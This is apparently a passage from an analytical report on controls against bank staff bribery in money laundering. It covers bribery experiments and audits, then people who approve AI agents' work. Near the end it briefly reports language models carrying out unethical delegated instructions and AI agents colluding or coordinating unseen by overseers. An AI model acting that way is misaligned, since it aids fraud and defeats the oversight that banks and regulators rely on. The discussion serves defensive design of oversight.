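| Who decided | What each official received | Deals that succeeded | Average bribe offered |
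|---|---|---|---|
| One official, one briber | The whole tripled bribe | 25% | 3.2 units |
| One official at a time, in groups with two bribers | The whole tripled bribe | 25% | 3.2 units |
| Two officials together | The whole tripled bribe each | 47% | 3.6 units |
| Two officials together | Half the tripled bribe each | 42% | 4.2 units |

The success rate of bribes was 25 per cent when one official decided alone, and it rose by at least two thirds when two decided together. If the two had decided independently, and each had been as willing as an official deciding alone, it would have dropped to around 6 per cent. The rise is statistically significant, although only 28 pairs of officials decided together. Making the two officials share the bribe reduced the success rate slightly, but bribers partly offset this by offering more.

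The veto failed because the official who could have used it often gave way. When two officials disagreed at first, they ended up helping the briber in 73 per cent of cases if each received the whole bribe and 53 per cent if they shared it. Without these changes of mind, about 24 and 22 per cent of deals would have succeeded, roughly the same as with a single official. This calculation is crude because each round affected the next, but it suggests that persuasion explains nearly all of the increase.

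In 56 per cent of the 132 statements in their messages, officials argued for a strategy that would earn more from the briber over time. They mentioned the harm to others in only 12 per cent. When somebody mentioned the harm, an argument for cooperating with the briber usually followed, and most of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal. Pairs also bargained better than individuals. They were more likely to reward large bribes and seem to have been less likely to reward small ones. One official suggested giving the briber nothing in return this time, so that he would know to pay more in the next round.

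### When a second approver might help

Schikora's design favored the briber. The briber's payment automatically went to both officials, who could talk to each other and stayed together for ten rounds. Neither official could earn anything by exposing the other. Bribery could not be detected in the experiment, and a fixed cost of 4 units represented that risk.

This is quite like the committee at Danske's Estonian branch, but much less like a bank where software sends a payment to a second employee in another city. There, the launderer would have to find out who the second employee was and approach her, and she might report him.

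Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, got the opposite result. In their experiment, the four-eyes rule significantly reduced corruption because it increased uncertainty. But the benefit disappeared when an intermediary knew the smallest bribe an official would accept. A corrupt bank employee could easily be such an intermediary, since she may know which colleagues need money and which sign without reading.

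It is also unclear how much communication between approvers matters. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student's seminar paper, compared pairs of bribe-takers who could communicate with pairs who could not, and found no significant effect. Perhaps it is enough to see that a colleague is willing, which Schikora's officials could do because they learned each other's choices before they could exchange messages.

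Another experiment applied the rule to the briber's side, where two people had to agree before paying a bribe. The rule had no effect in a single encounter but reduced bribes when the players met repeatedly. This could help a company that wants to stop its sales staff from bribing officials, but a bank cannot impose it on launderers.

A second signature is therefore most useful when the bank picks the second approver, hides her name from the first approver, and gives her information that the first approver did not prepare. The experiments have not tested these three measures together, but each would remove something that helped the bribers in Munich or Tallinn.

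### Why rotation makes bribes less reliable

In *Staff Rotation*, a working paper that led to a journal article in 2004, Abbink (1999) used the version of the bribery game with the risk of disqualification. The only change was that the computer paired firms and officials afresh in every round, instead of keeping the same pairs for 30 rounds. With 54 new participants, the average offer fell by 44 per cent, from 2.93 to 1.65 talers, and corrupt decisions fell by two thirds, from 43 to 14 per cent of rounds. Rotation had a larger effect than the risk of disqualification had in the earlier experiment.

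When the same two players stayed together, the firm could reward the official later. Firms offered on average 3.4 talers more after a corrupt decision than after an honest one, so an official who took a bribe and did nothing in return could expect to lose future income. Under rotation, the next bribe would probably come from a different firm. The difference in offers shrank to 1.2 talers, officials did fewer favours even after taking a bribe, and firms paid less.

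The officials refused bribes about as often as before, but did less in return for the ones they accepted. Rotation seems to have worked largely by making the officials untrustworthy to the people bribing them.

Later experiments had broadly similar results. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, bribed officials in both countries returned the favour less often to strangers than to regular partners. German firms anticipated this, so they offered fewer and smaller bribes.

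*Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour if they accepted a bribe, so firms did not have to fear that an official would just keep the money. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but it led officials to accept fewer bribes and make fewer corrupt decisions. Rotation must therefore do more than encourage officials to cheat bribers. For example, an official may feel less safe taking money from a stranger.

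In Abbink's experiment, players met a randomly chosen, anonymous partner every few minutes. No employer could rotate staff that thoroughly. Customs services that use rotation move officials between offices at regular intervals, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. A bank could do the same with tellers, but a customer can follow a teller to her new branch or text her. Gerardo Aquino could have phoned the card hotline from any TD branch. Da Ying Sze used so many branches that moving one of his tellers might have had little effect on him.

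Rotation also has drawbacks. Abbink acknowledges that staff need more training and know less about the work they take over. In a bank, rotation would also move honest tellers who know their customers well enough to notice when something is odd. A bank could avoid some of these problems by leaving tellers where they are and having software randomly assign requests, such as those to unblock a card, so that a launderer would deal with a stranger each time.

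### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4 per cent of such projects. Olken chose 283 of the villages by lottery, and these villages learned before construction began that an audit was certain. To estimate how much money went missing, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, worked out what each road should have cost, and compared this with the village's accounts.

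In villages with the usual small chance of an audit, 27.7 per cent of spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages where an audit was certain. In one version of the analysis, the reduction was about five percentage points and not statistically significant. But when Olken included smaller works built with the roads, such as culverts, the reduction was about nine points in every version. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, so the threat of an audit probably caused most of the reduction.

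Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared in villages that knew they would be audited. Auditors found problems in 90 per cent of these villages, but these were mostly missing receipts or skipped procedures, which do not prove theft. A bank that audits closed alerts has a similar problem, because a bribed analyst can write a tidy explanation for closing an alert.

Auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, and audits had the greatest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. In those villages, Olken estimated that only about 6 per cent of spending would go missing. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so the fear of losing office was probably a large part of the deterrent.

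Some of the corruption may also have changed form. Project officials gave more of the jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit, and the auditors did not check family ties. Hiring a relative is not always corrupt, but the increase suggests that people look for benefits an audit does not cover.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally choose and pay the private auditors who report their pollution to the government. These reports were often false. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59 per cent, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably did not take them all.

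Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different audit system on 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, with a 20 per cent chance of a recheck. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the agency's.

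Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80 per cent. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution the most.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one. Better recruitment could not have caused the difference, because these were the same people. An employer that blames corruption only on character may overlook how much the job itself encourages it.

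The researchers introduced all the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Gujarat already barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licence, but these rules were not enough. The three-year limit is a kind of rotation, but the plant chose the replacement, so a new auditor had the same reason to please it as the old one. The large effect of rotation in the laboratory may therefore depend on participants being unable to choose their partners.

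### Students, road builders and bank staff

The players in Abbink's rotation experiment earned an average of about €18 for an hour and a half, and Schikora's earned about €14. They could lose no more than the day's earnings, whereas Wilfredo Aquino received a prison sentence. Neither experiment's instructions mentioned bribery, although Schikora cites earlier research in which leaving it out made no significant difference.

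The size of these effects is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a bank. Their direction is more believable when the reason for it should also apply there. A launderer has as much reason as a student to worry that a stranger will take his bribe and do nothing, and probably more, since the stranger might also call the police.

Averages can also mislead by hiding differences between individuals. In the game with fixed pairs and a risk of disqualification, two of the 18 officials never made a corrupt decision, while another made one in 93 per cent of rounds. A launderer, unlike the firms in the game, can often choose his banker, and he will look for someone like that last official. A control that makes the typical employee more honest may do little to stop him if such a banker remains in her job.

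The field experiments involved real jobs and much larger sums, but their auditors could take physical measurements, for example by digging up a road or retesting a chimney's emissions. A bank seldom learns whether the money behind an alert was criminal, so a second reviewer can only offer another opinion on that question. The reviewer can still check some facts, such as who brought the cash to the counter or whether a new customer was in the branch. The case for random rechecks is therefore much stronger for account opening and currency transaction reports (CTRs) than for decisions to close alerts.

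Gujarat also differs from the TD cases in that the plants paid their auditors openly, and an auditor who wanted more business had reason to be lenient. This is closer to a bank that tolerates a suspicious customer for the fees than to a teller who secretly takes gift cards. Paying auditors from a central fund removed that reason to be lenient, but would not by itself stop a secret payment.

### Leave, account checks and whistleblowers

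Support for several other controls that banks use comes mainly from custom or from reasoning about known cases. One is compulsory leave, which requires an employee to stay away for a set number of days while a colleague does her work. Unlike rotation, it returns the employee to the same job, so her relationship with a briber can survive. Its value depends on the colleague noticing something. If Gerardo Aquino had been away when his client asked him to unblock cards in August 2023, the client would have had to wait, as a patient launderer could, or ask somebody else, and a request to an honest colleague might have exposed them both. Organisations with compulsory holidays or job rotation report smaller frauds in the fraud examiners' survey, but that comparison cannot show that the holidays are the reason.

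Checking employees' own accounts is easier to justify, since TD could have found some of its insiders' Zelle bribes that way. But staff and launderers might adapt, as the Indonesian officials did by hiring more relatives. Once staff know about the checks, launderers can switch to gift cards, which Sze already used, or pay a relative with an account at another bank. The checks would still be worthwhile, since they are cheap and make bribes more awkward to pay, but a bank should expect them to work best at first.

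The nearest field evidence on whistleblowing comes from another part of Olken's study. In some villages, Olken's team handed out invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in others it added anonymous comment forms. Neither had much effect on average. The forms reduced missing money when schools distributed them, but not when they were handed out by local leaders, who could give them to their supporters. A bank's hotline could fail in the same way if reports go to the manager they concern, as might have happened in Danske's Estonian unit.

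The invitations reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials. Villagers had a strong reason to watch their own pay, but each could leave the job of checking the gravel to others. Laundering is more like the missing gravel, because no customer or colleague loses money directly when a teller leaves a name off a form. Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation removes one deterrent to reporting but adds no incentive to report.

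*The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026) builds this difficulty into a bribery game. A monitor can pay to report an attempted bribe, but the briber is fined only half the time. Reporting was even less effective at TD, where tellers' reports about Sze did not stop his deposits. A reward could make up for the cost and uncertainty of reporting, but the case for paying one in a bank still rests mainly on economic theory, and in that theory large rewards also encourage false accusations.

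### Experiments with software

None of these experiments tests whether automation makes the remaining staff easier to corrupt. An experimenter could test this by adapting the bribery game so that software settles nine rounds out of ten honestly and the official decides the tenth, with the stakes and the largest possible bribe both ten times as high. If the official made the corrupt decision much more often than in the ordinary game, the claim would have some support.

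*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) compares how dishonestly people behave when a human or a machine checks their statements, and notes that there was still little research on automated checking. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) compares how people follow rules under human and AI authority. Both study people whom software checks or directs, whereas a briber needs someone who can overrule the software.

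In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues let participants ask a human or a large language model to cheat on their behalf. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions that named the task made the models comply less often, but usually did not stop them. Newer models may behave differently.

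If a bank's software behaved like those models, a corrupt employee might need fewer accomplices. At TD, a second bribed employee in Florida issued the cards for some accounts opened in New Jersey. A software agent that simply followed instructions would have issued them without a bribe.

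## People who approve the work of AI systems

By late 2026, some banks were using AI agents for part of their money-laundering checks. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching records, reading documents and writing a report. Often an action takes effect only if a person, called a human approver, accepts the agent's result. Launderers who once bribed tellers and staff who opened accounts might want to bribe the approver instead.

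The convicted employees described so far filled in forms, issued cards and dealt with older software. None of them approved the work of an AI agent. The prediction that approvers will face the same pressure is therefore an inference from other jobs, and its reliability depends on how closely those jobs resemble the approver's.

### What AI agents do in banks

Banks have said most about the AI agents that check customers. At Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private banking arm, relationship managers used to take ten days on average to prepare a source-of-wealth report, which explains how a rich customer came by their money. It now takes about an hour, because an agent gathers the information from customer records and supporting documents, points out gaps and drafts the report. Ruth Yeo, a relationship manager quoted by the bank, says she now only needs to verify the uploaded details and refine the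 draft. Relationship managers and compliance teams keep the final approval, according to OCBC's *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data*.

In July 2026, OCBC (2026) announced a larger system called HELIOS, which does most of the customer check before the relationship manager first approaches the customer. Opening a private account now takes 15 business days, about half the industry median, and the bank thinks simple cases could take one day. Here too, staff remain accountable for "review, judgment and decision making".

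Agents also make many small choices while preparing a file. At Goldman Sachs, they read clients' documents and decide, for example, whether to ask for another document, or whether a client's spouse co-owns a company and needs a separate check. American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* quotes a description of these choices as "micro decisions within boundaries". A person who approves the whole file may never look at most of these choices.

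Software was closing some alerts before language-model agents arrived. Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, studied a European bank in 2020 and 2021 while it tested a model that scored alerts for risk from 1 to 100. In one version, the software closed the lowest-scoring alerts and a dedicated team checked the closures. Closing these alerts automatically cut investigators' workload by about 20 per cent. In the other version, people still reviewed every alert but took the high-scoring ones first.

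Agents seem to have made less progress with alerts than with customer checks. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a report by Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, describes AI at four banks. One global bank uses it to monitor more than a billion transactions a month, with 60 per cent fewer false positives than before. But at a regional bank, an agent that writes investigation reports was still a proof of concept.

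A test published in December 2026 suggests why banks might hesitate. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports that the software company Bretton AI gave 14 models 79 alert investigations. A model passed an investigation only if it correctly decided whether to escalate the alert and left an accurate record that the bank could defend. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43 per cent. Across all the models, 65 per cent of decisions matched those of human analysts, but only 28 per cent of attempts also met the standard for the record. In cases with ten or more counterparties, the pass rate fell to 13 per cent.

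Bretton sells AI services to banks, so it has some interest in showing that general-purpose models are not enough by themselves. The figures also don't measure how often two human analysts would have agreed. Still, an approver who accepted everything these models decided would often be wrong, so human review is needed for now.

### What regulators ask for

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) puts responsibility for AI on a bank's board and senior management, who must be able to explain how a model works and how they manage over-reliance on it. Its head of enforcement, Raymond Chan, said in 2026 that AI applications now sometimes make decisions instead of merely assisting, and that the regulator would never accept a bank blaming the machine for a problem (The Standard, *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA*, 2026). The regulator has also collected implementation plans from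 the larger banks and scheduled a workshop on AI agents for June (HKMA, 2026).

American regulators may give banks a reason to automate faster. Under the rule the Treasury proposed in April, FinCEN's director would consider a bank's use of innovative tools such as AI when deciding whether to take action against it, according to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Treasury would also tell auditors not to substitute their own subjective judgment for the bank's. That could discourage an auditor from reopening closed alerts, though she could still check facts, such as whether a document was genuine.

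The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), a law against money laundering, goes further and requires human approvers for some decisions. Under *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), a bank may use AI to decide whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or how closely to check one, but only with "meaningful human intervention". The article does not define "meaningful". It also does not list closing an alert among these decisions, so a bank may have more freedom to automate that. TD's insiders sold new accounts, and opening an account is one of the steps where European law will require a person to be involved.

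The same regulation also covers that person's honesty. The European Union's *Article 13 Integrity of employees* (2024) requires banks to assess the honesty and integrity of staff who do compliance work, before they start and regularly afterwards. Repeating the assessment matters because Gerardo Aquino had been at TD for about ten years before he apparently took his first bribe. Employees must also disclose close private or professional relationships with customers, and the bank must keep them away from compliance work on those customers. Read literally, this would stop a relationship manager from approving an agent's report on her own client, which is what the Singaporean system has her do. European banks and their supervisors will have to decide how broadly to apply the rule.

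The better-known rule on human oversight is in the EU's AI Act, which covers many industries. The rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. The article does not mention bribery, honesty or conflicts of interest.

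The EU AI Act contains one four-eyes rule. At least two people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces, before anyone acts on it. They must have "the necessary competence, training and authority", which suggests that lawmakers were more worried about mistakes than corruption.

Article 14 may not apply to banks' money-laundering tools. The European Union (2024) lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and it is unclear whether that exemption covers laundering tools. Obligations for the listed uses start on 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Article 14 has no integrity check like the one for bank staff, and this gap is probably more important outside banking. For example, an official who confirms an AI system's decisions on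 welfare benefits will come under Article 14, though ordinary bribery laws still apply to her.

### Three favours an approver could sell

The insiders in the bank cases entered false information, got exceptions granted or failed to report what they saw. A person who approves an AI system's work could do something similar to each of these.

| Conduct in the bank cases | What a human approver could do | Who might pay, and for what |
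|---|---|---|
| TD staff put the wrong names on forms | Confirm forged papers that an agent uses for its report | A customer with criminal wealth, for a clean file |
| Gerardo Aquino vouched for withdrawals on frozen cards | Release a payment or account that an agent has blocked | A launderer whose money is stuck, for its release |
| Staff who recognised Sze's activity did not report it | Accept an agent's mistaken advice to close an alert, or reject its advice to escalate | A launderer with a useful account, for silence |

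Of the tactics corrupt bank staff have used, supplying false facts carries over most directly to AI systems. An agent that drafts a source-of-wealth report from uploaded documents may turn a forged contract into a convincing account of a business sale. At Danske, Mihhail Murnikov allegedly offered to make such forgeries. A corrupt banker using an agent would still need the forged contract, but the agent would write most of the report.

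HELIOS makes forged documents harder to use, because it collects information about the customer before the banker supplies any. A forged contract then has to match that information. This protection depends on the quality of the other sources, and a shell company registered in a secretive country may leave few records to check the contract against.

Software can sometimes find evidence of who is behind an account without relying on an employee to record it. A digital bank in the HKMA's report compares the photographs that customers submit when they open accounts or confirm their identity. It found the same unknown person in the photographs of several account holders, who apparently controlled all of their accounts. At TD, by contrast, Da Ying Sze's name was recorded only if a teller typed it in.

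In Hong Kong, customers opened 74 per cent of new accounts remotely in the last quarter of 2025, so in most cases there was no branch employee to bribe. But people still decide which faces go on the watchlist, and the bank's experts label suspicious images to train the model. A launderer might bribe one of them to leave a face out.

An exception's value to a launderer depends partly on how good the agent is. If the agent blocks many honest customers, approvers will often release payments, and one corrupt release will be hard to notice. When models and analysts disagree in 35 per cent of cases, as they did in Bretton's test, overruling the software is routine. If agents improve until honest approvers seldom need to overrule them, each override will be easier to notice, but launderers will also have more reason to want one.

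Suspicious activity may go unescalated even if nobody is bribed. TD's analysts closed the jewellers' alerts without any known bribe. Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they wrongly flagged innocent activity. When a model misses one, the approver only has to agree, and the file then shows that the software and a person reached the same conclusion. A launderer would have reason to pay the approver only if he expected her to read the file properly.

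Outside banks, a supplier might bribe a manager who approves an AI agent's purchase orders, or an applicant might bribe an official who confirms an AI system's decision on benefits. People already pay such bribes where no AI is involved. The bank cases add little to what is known about them, except that some employees will take a serious legal risk for a few thousand dollars.

### Inattentive approvers and corrupt ones

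In June, *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reported that bank leaders were starting to worry about bored staff missing the errors of models that are right most of the time. This concern, like the AI Act's warning about automation bias, is about approvers who don't look closely, but a bribed approver may look very carefully, at least at the case she was bribed to approve.

Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 decisions a month and 20 of them are wrong. A careful, honest approver rejects those 20, so she approves 98 per cent. A bored colleague approves all 1,000. A bribed colleague rejects 19 and approves the one she was paid to approve, so she approves 98.1 per cent. A manager who checks approval rates will notice the bored approver, but the bribed one will seem among the best on the team.

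Planted test cases have the same limitation. A bank can slip known errors into the queue to see whether approvers catch them, and this should expose approvers who are too bored to pay attention. A bribed approver will still catch the planted errors, because none of them involves the customer who is paying her.

Random rechecks can work against both, but slowly. If the bribed approver lets through one bad case a month and the bank rechecks 5 per cent of approvals, it has about a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one of her cases within a year. That one case would look like an honest mistake. To recognise it as deliberate, the bank would have to review all her decisions on the same customer and any connected customers.

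The software's output can also affect an approver's judgment. Gerlings and Constantiou found signs that a model's output could bias investigators, and they suggest that explanations tied to the context of the case may reduce this. Explanations would also help auditors, who could compare them with the approver's written reasons. A score alone would give auditors less to compare, and a corrupt investigator can use a low score as an excuse to close the alert.

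Inattention also lowers the price of a bribe. Launderers don't need to bribe an approver who approves everything, so a bank that gets its approvers to pay attention may give launderers their first reason to approach them. Banks should still reduce approvers' boredom, but they should introduce measures against bribery at the same time.

Some approvers who are neither bored nor bribed may prefer not to know about problems with the work they approve. In experiments by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, people were more dishonest when they could give a machine a general goal, such as making more money, than when they had to spell out the cheating themselves. Similarly, a relationship manager who earns more when she brings in clients could ask an agent for the strongest case for accepting one, then approve what it writes. This is an extrapolation, because the participants gave instructions and did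 not approve finished work, but it fits what happened at TD, where staff found reasons to accept lucrative customers.

OCBC's new system may also affect what compliance staff want. Its compliance function now refers promising potential customers to the bankers, which Loretta Yuen, the head of legal and compliance, describes as "originating opportunities". This has the advantage that those customers have gone through more checks earlier, but a department that recommended a customer may find it harder to recommend closing his account two years later.

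### Why outsiders might bribe approvers

One reason to expect bribery is that if agents do most of the work, fewer people may decide more cases, and a launderer could afford to offer each of them more. The time needed for a source-of-wealth report has dropped from ten days to one hour, so a banker working eight-hour days could in theory sign off on 80 reports in the time that one used to take. The real increase is probably much smaller, because OCBC says its bankers will use the time saved to deepen relationships with customers.

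Alert review had changed less, at least at the European bank. If software removes 20 per cent of the work, a bank can cut its reviewers by about the same share, and each remaining reviewer handles as many alerts as before. That cut is much smaller than in the example where ten reviewers replaced 100 clerks.

Better software can make each decision about an alert matter more, even if staff numbers stay the same. Suppose that two in every 100 alerts are real, matching the 98 per cent false-positive rate that researchers often quote. Hong Kong's global bank cut false positives by 60 per cent and detected two to four times as much suspicious activity. In this example, the same changes would leave about 39 false alerts and four to eight real ones, raising the share that are real from 2 per cent to between 9 and 17 per cent. Closing an alert would then be worth more to launderers on average. It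 would also be harder to defend, because the excuse that most alerts are false would be weaker.

Launderers can afford to bribe bank staff, and the TD cases show that small bribes can be enough. They also know how to recruit staff they meet. Sze could hand a gift card across the counter, and Gerardo Aquino exchanged texts with his client. A relationship manager who approves an AI agent's work is just as easy to reach, since meeting customers is her job. An alert reviewer in another city is harder to reach unless a colleague tells them who she is.

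### What could make bribery harder

AI agents can leave a much fuller record than a teller does. A bank can log which documents the agent read, what it recommended, how long the approver had the file open and what she changed. These logs deter people only if somebody reads them. TD already had enough records to find its insiders but did not sort them by employee until after an arrest. At the European bank, coordinators already tracked how many alerts each investigator closed and escalated in each scenario, so banks can compare employees in this way without new technology.

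Random assignment would stop a launderer from choosing his approver, but specialisation shrinks the pool of possible reviewers. Investigators at the same bank often worked in teams that handled particular scenarios or knew local rules. If a bank has 100 reviewers but only five can read a customer's documents, a launderer who has bribed one of the five has a one-in-five chance of getting her each time, instead of one in 100. AI translation might widen the pool. Random assignment makes little sense for relationship managers, because customers would lose the benefit of a banker who knows them, but the bank could still send the final approval to someone who doesn't know the customer.

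Hard limits would be the strongest protection, but European law restricts how far they can go. Article 14 requires that people be able to override or reverse the output of high-risk systems, and Article 76 requires human intervention before a bank refuses a customer. These rules are justified because a software mistake can cut an honest person off from their bank account.

A bank can satisfy much of Article 14 without letting any one person release blocked payments alone, because the article refers to "natural persons" and does not require that any one of them be able to act independently. The bank could let a single approver stop a payment but require two, chosen at random and working separately, to release one that the software has blocked. Honest customers whose payments were blocked would wait longer, and the bank would pay for the extra reviews.

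The bank cases therefore apply best to approvers who know the customer and supply or confirm the facts, such as relationship managers, and less well to reviewers who receive cases at random and never meet anyone involved. AI agents currently seem to be changing the first group's work the most.

### AI reviewers instead of people

One response is to have a second AI system approve what the first one does. A gift card would not influence an AI reviewer. It can also examine every case, so a bank would not have to rely on samples.

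Bribery would still be possible because people would write the reviewer's instructions, set its thresholds and choose its training examples. A teller who left out Sze's name falsified one report at a time, but an employee who changes what the reviewer treats as suspicious could affect every case it handles. Controls on changes would therefore matter more than controls on individual decisions. Few employees would be able to make such changes, and a bank could require several people to agree to each one and rerun old cases to see its effect.

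A second reviewer also helps only if it catches what the first one misses. In Bretton's test, all 14 models failed the same 24 of the 79 cases. If each model had failed independently at the average rate, all 14 would be expected to fail together on about one case. Some of the 24 may have been very hard, and a model could fail because of a poor record even if its decision was right. But on nearly a third of the cases, adding any of the other 13 models as a reviewer would not have assured the bank of a sound result.

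AI reviewers might also copy one another. If one approved a badly supported file and the others could see its decision, they might approve similar files. A bank could then have something like the captured unit that prosecutors describe at Danske, without anyone having paid a bribe. The bank could reduce that risk by hiding each reviewer's decisions from the others, much as Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme depends on keeping two human supervisors apart.

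Punishment also works differently for AI agents than for people. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, examine how safeguards against collusion between people might apply to AI agents. They describe a simulation in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high together, and the collusion nearly vanished once researchers added a large enough penalty for charging above the market average. Penalties can therefore work on software that learns, but outside a simulation it is hard to trace a bad outcome to one agent, and a developer can copy or slightly alter an agent that has a poor record. The paper also cites evidence that language-model agents can sometimes coordinate without an overseer noticing.

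Replacing people would also remove staff who report suspicious activity. TD's tellers could see Sze at the counter, whereas an AI reviewer has only the data that the bank gives it. OCBC counts less back-and-forth between customers, bankers and compliance staff as a benefit of its system. It mostly is, but staff might also notice an evasive answer during those conversations.

Idowu and colleagues propose dedicated whistleblower agents, which would earn rewards for exposing collusion. Such an agent would have no job to lose, though large rewards could encourage false accusations, as they can with people. It would also need someone willing to act on its reports, and TD's tellers often had no such person.
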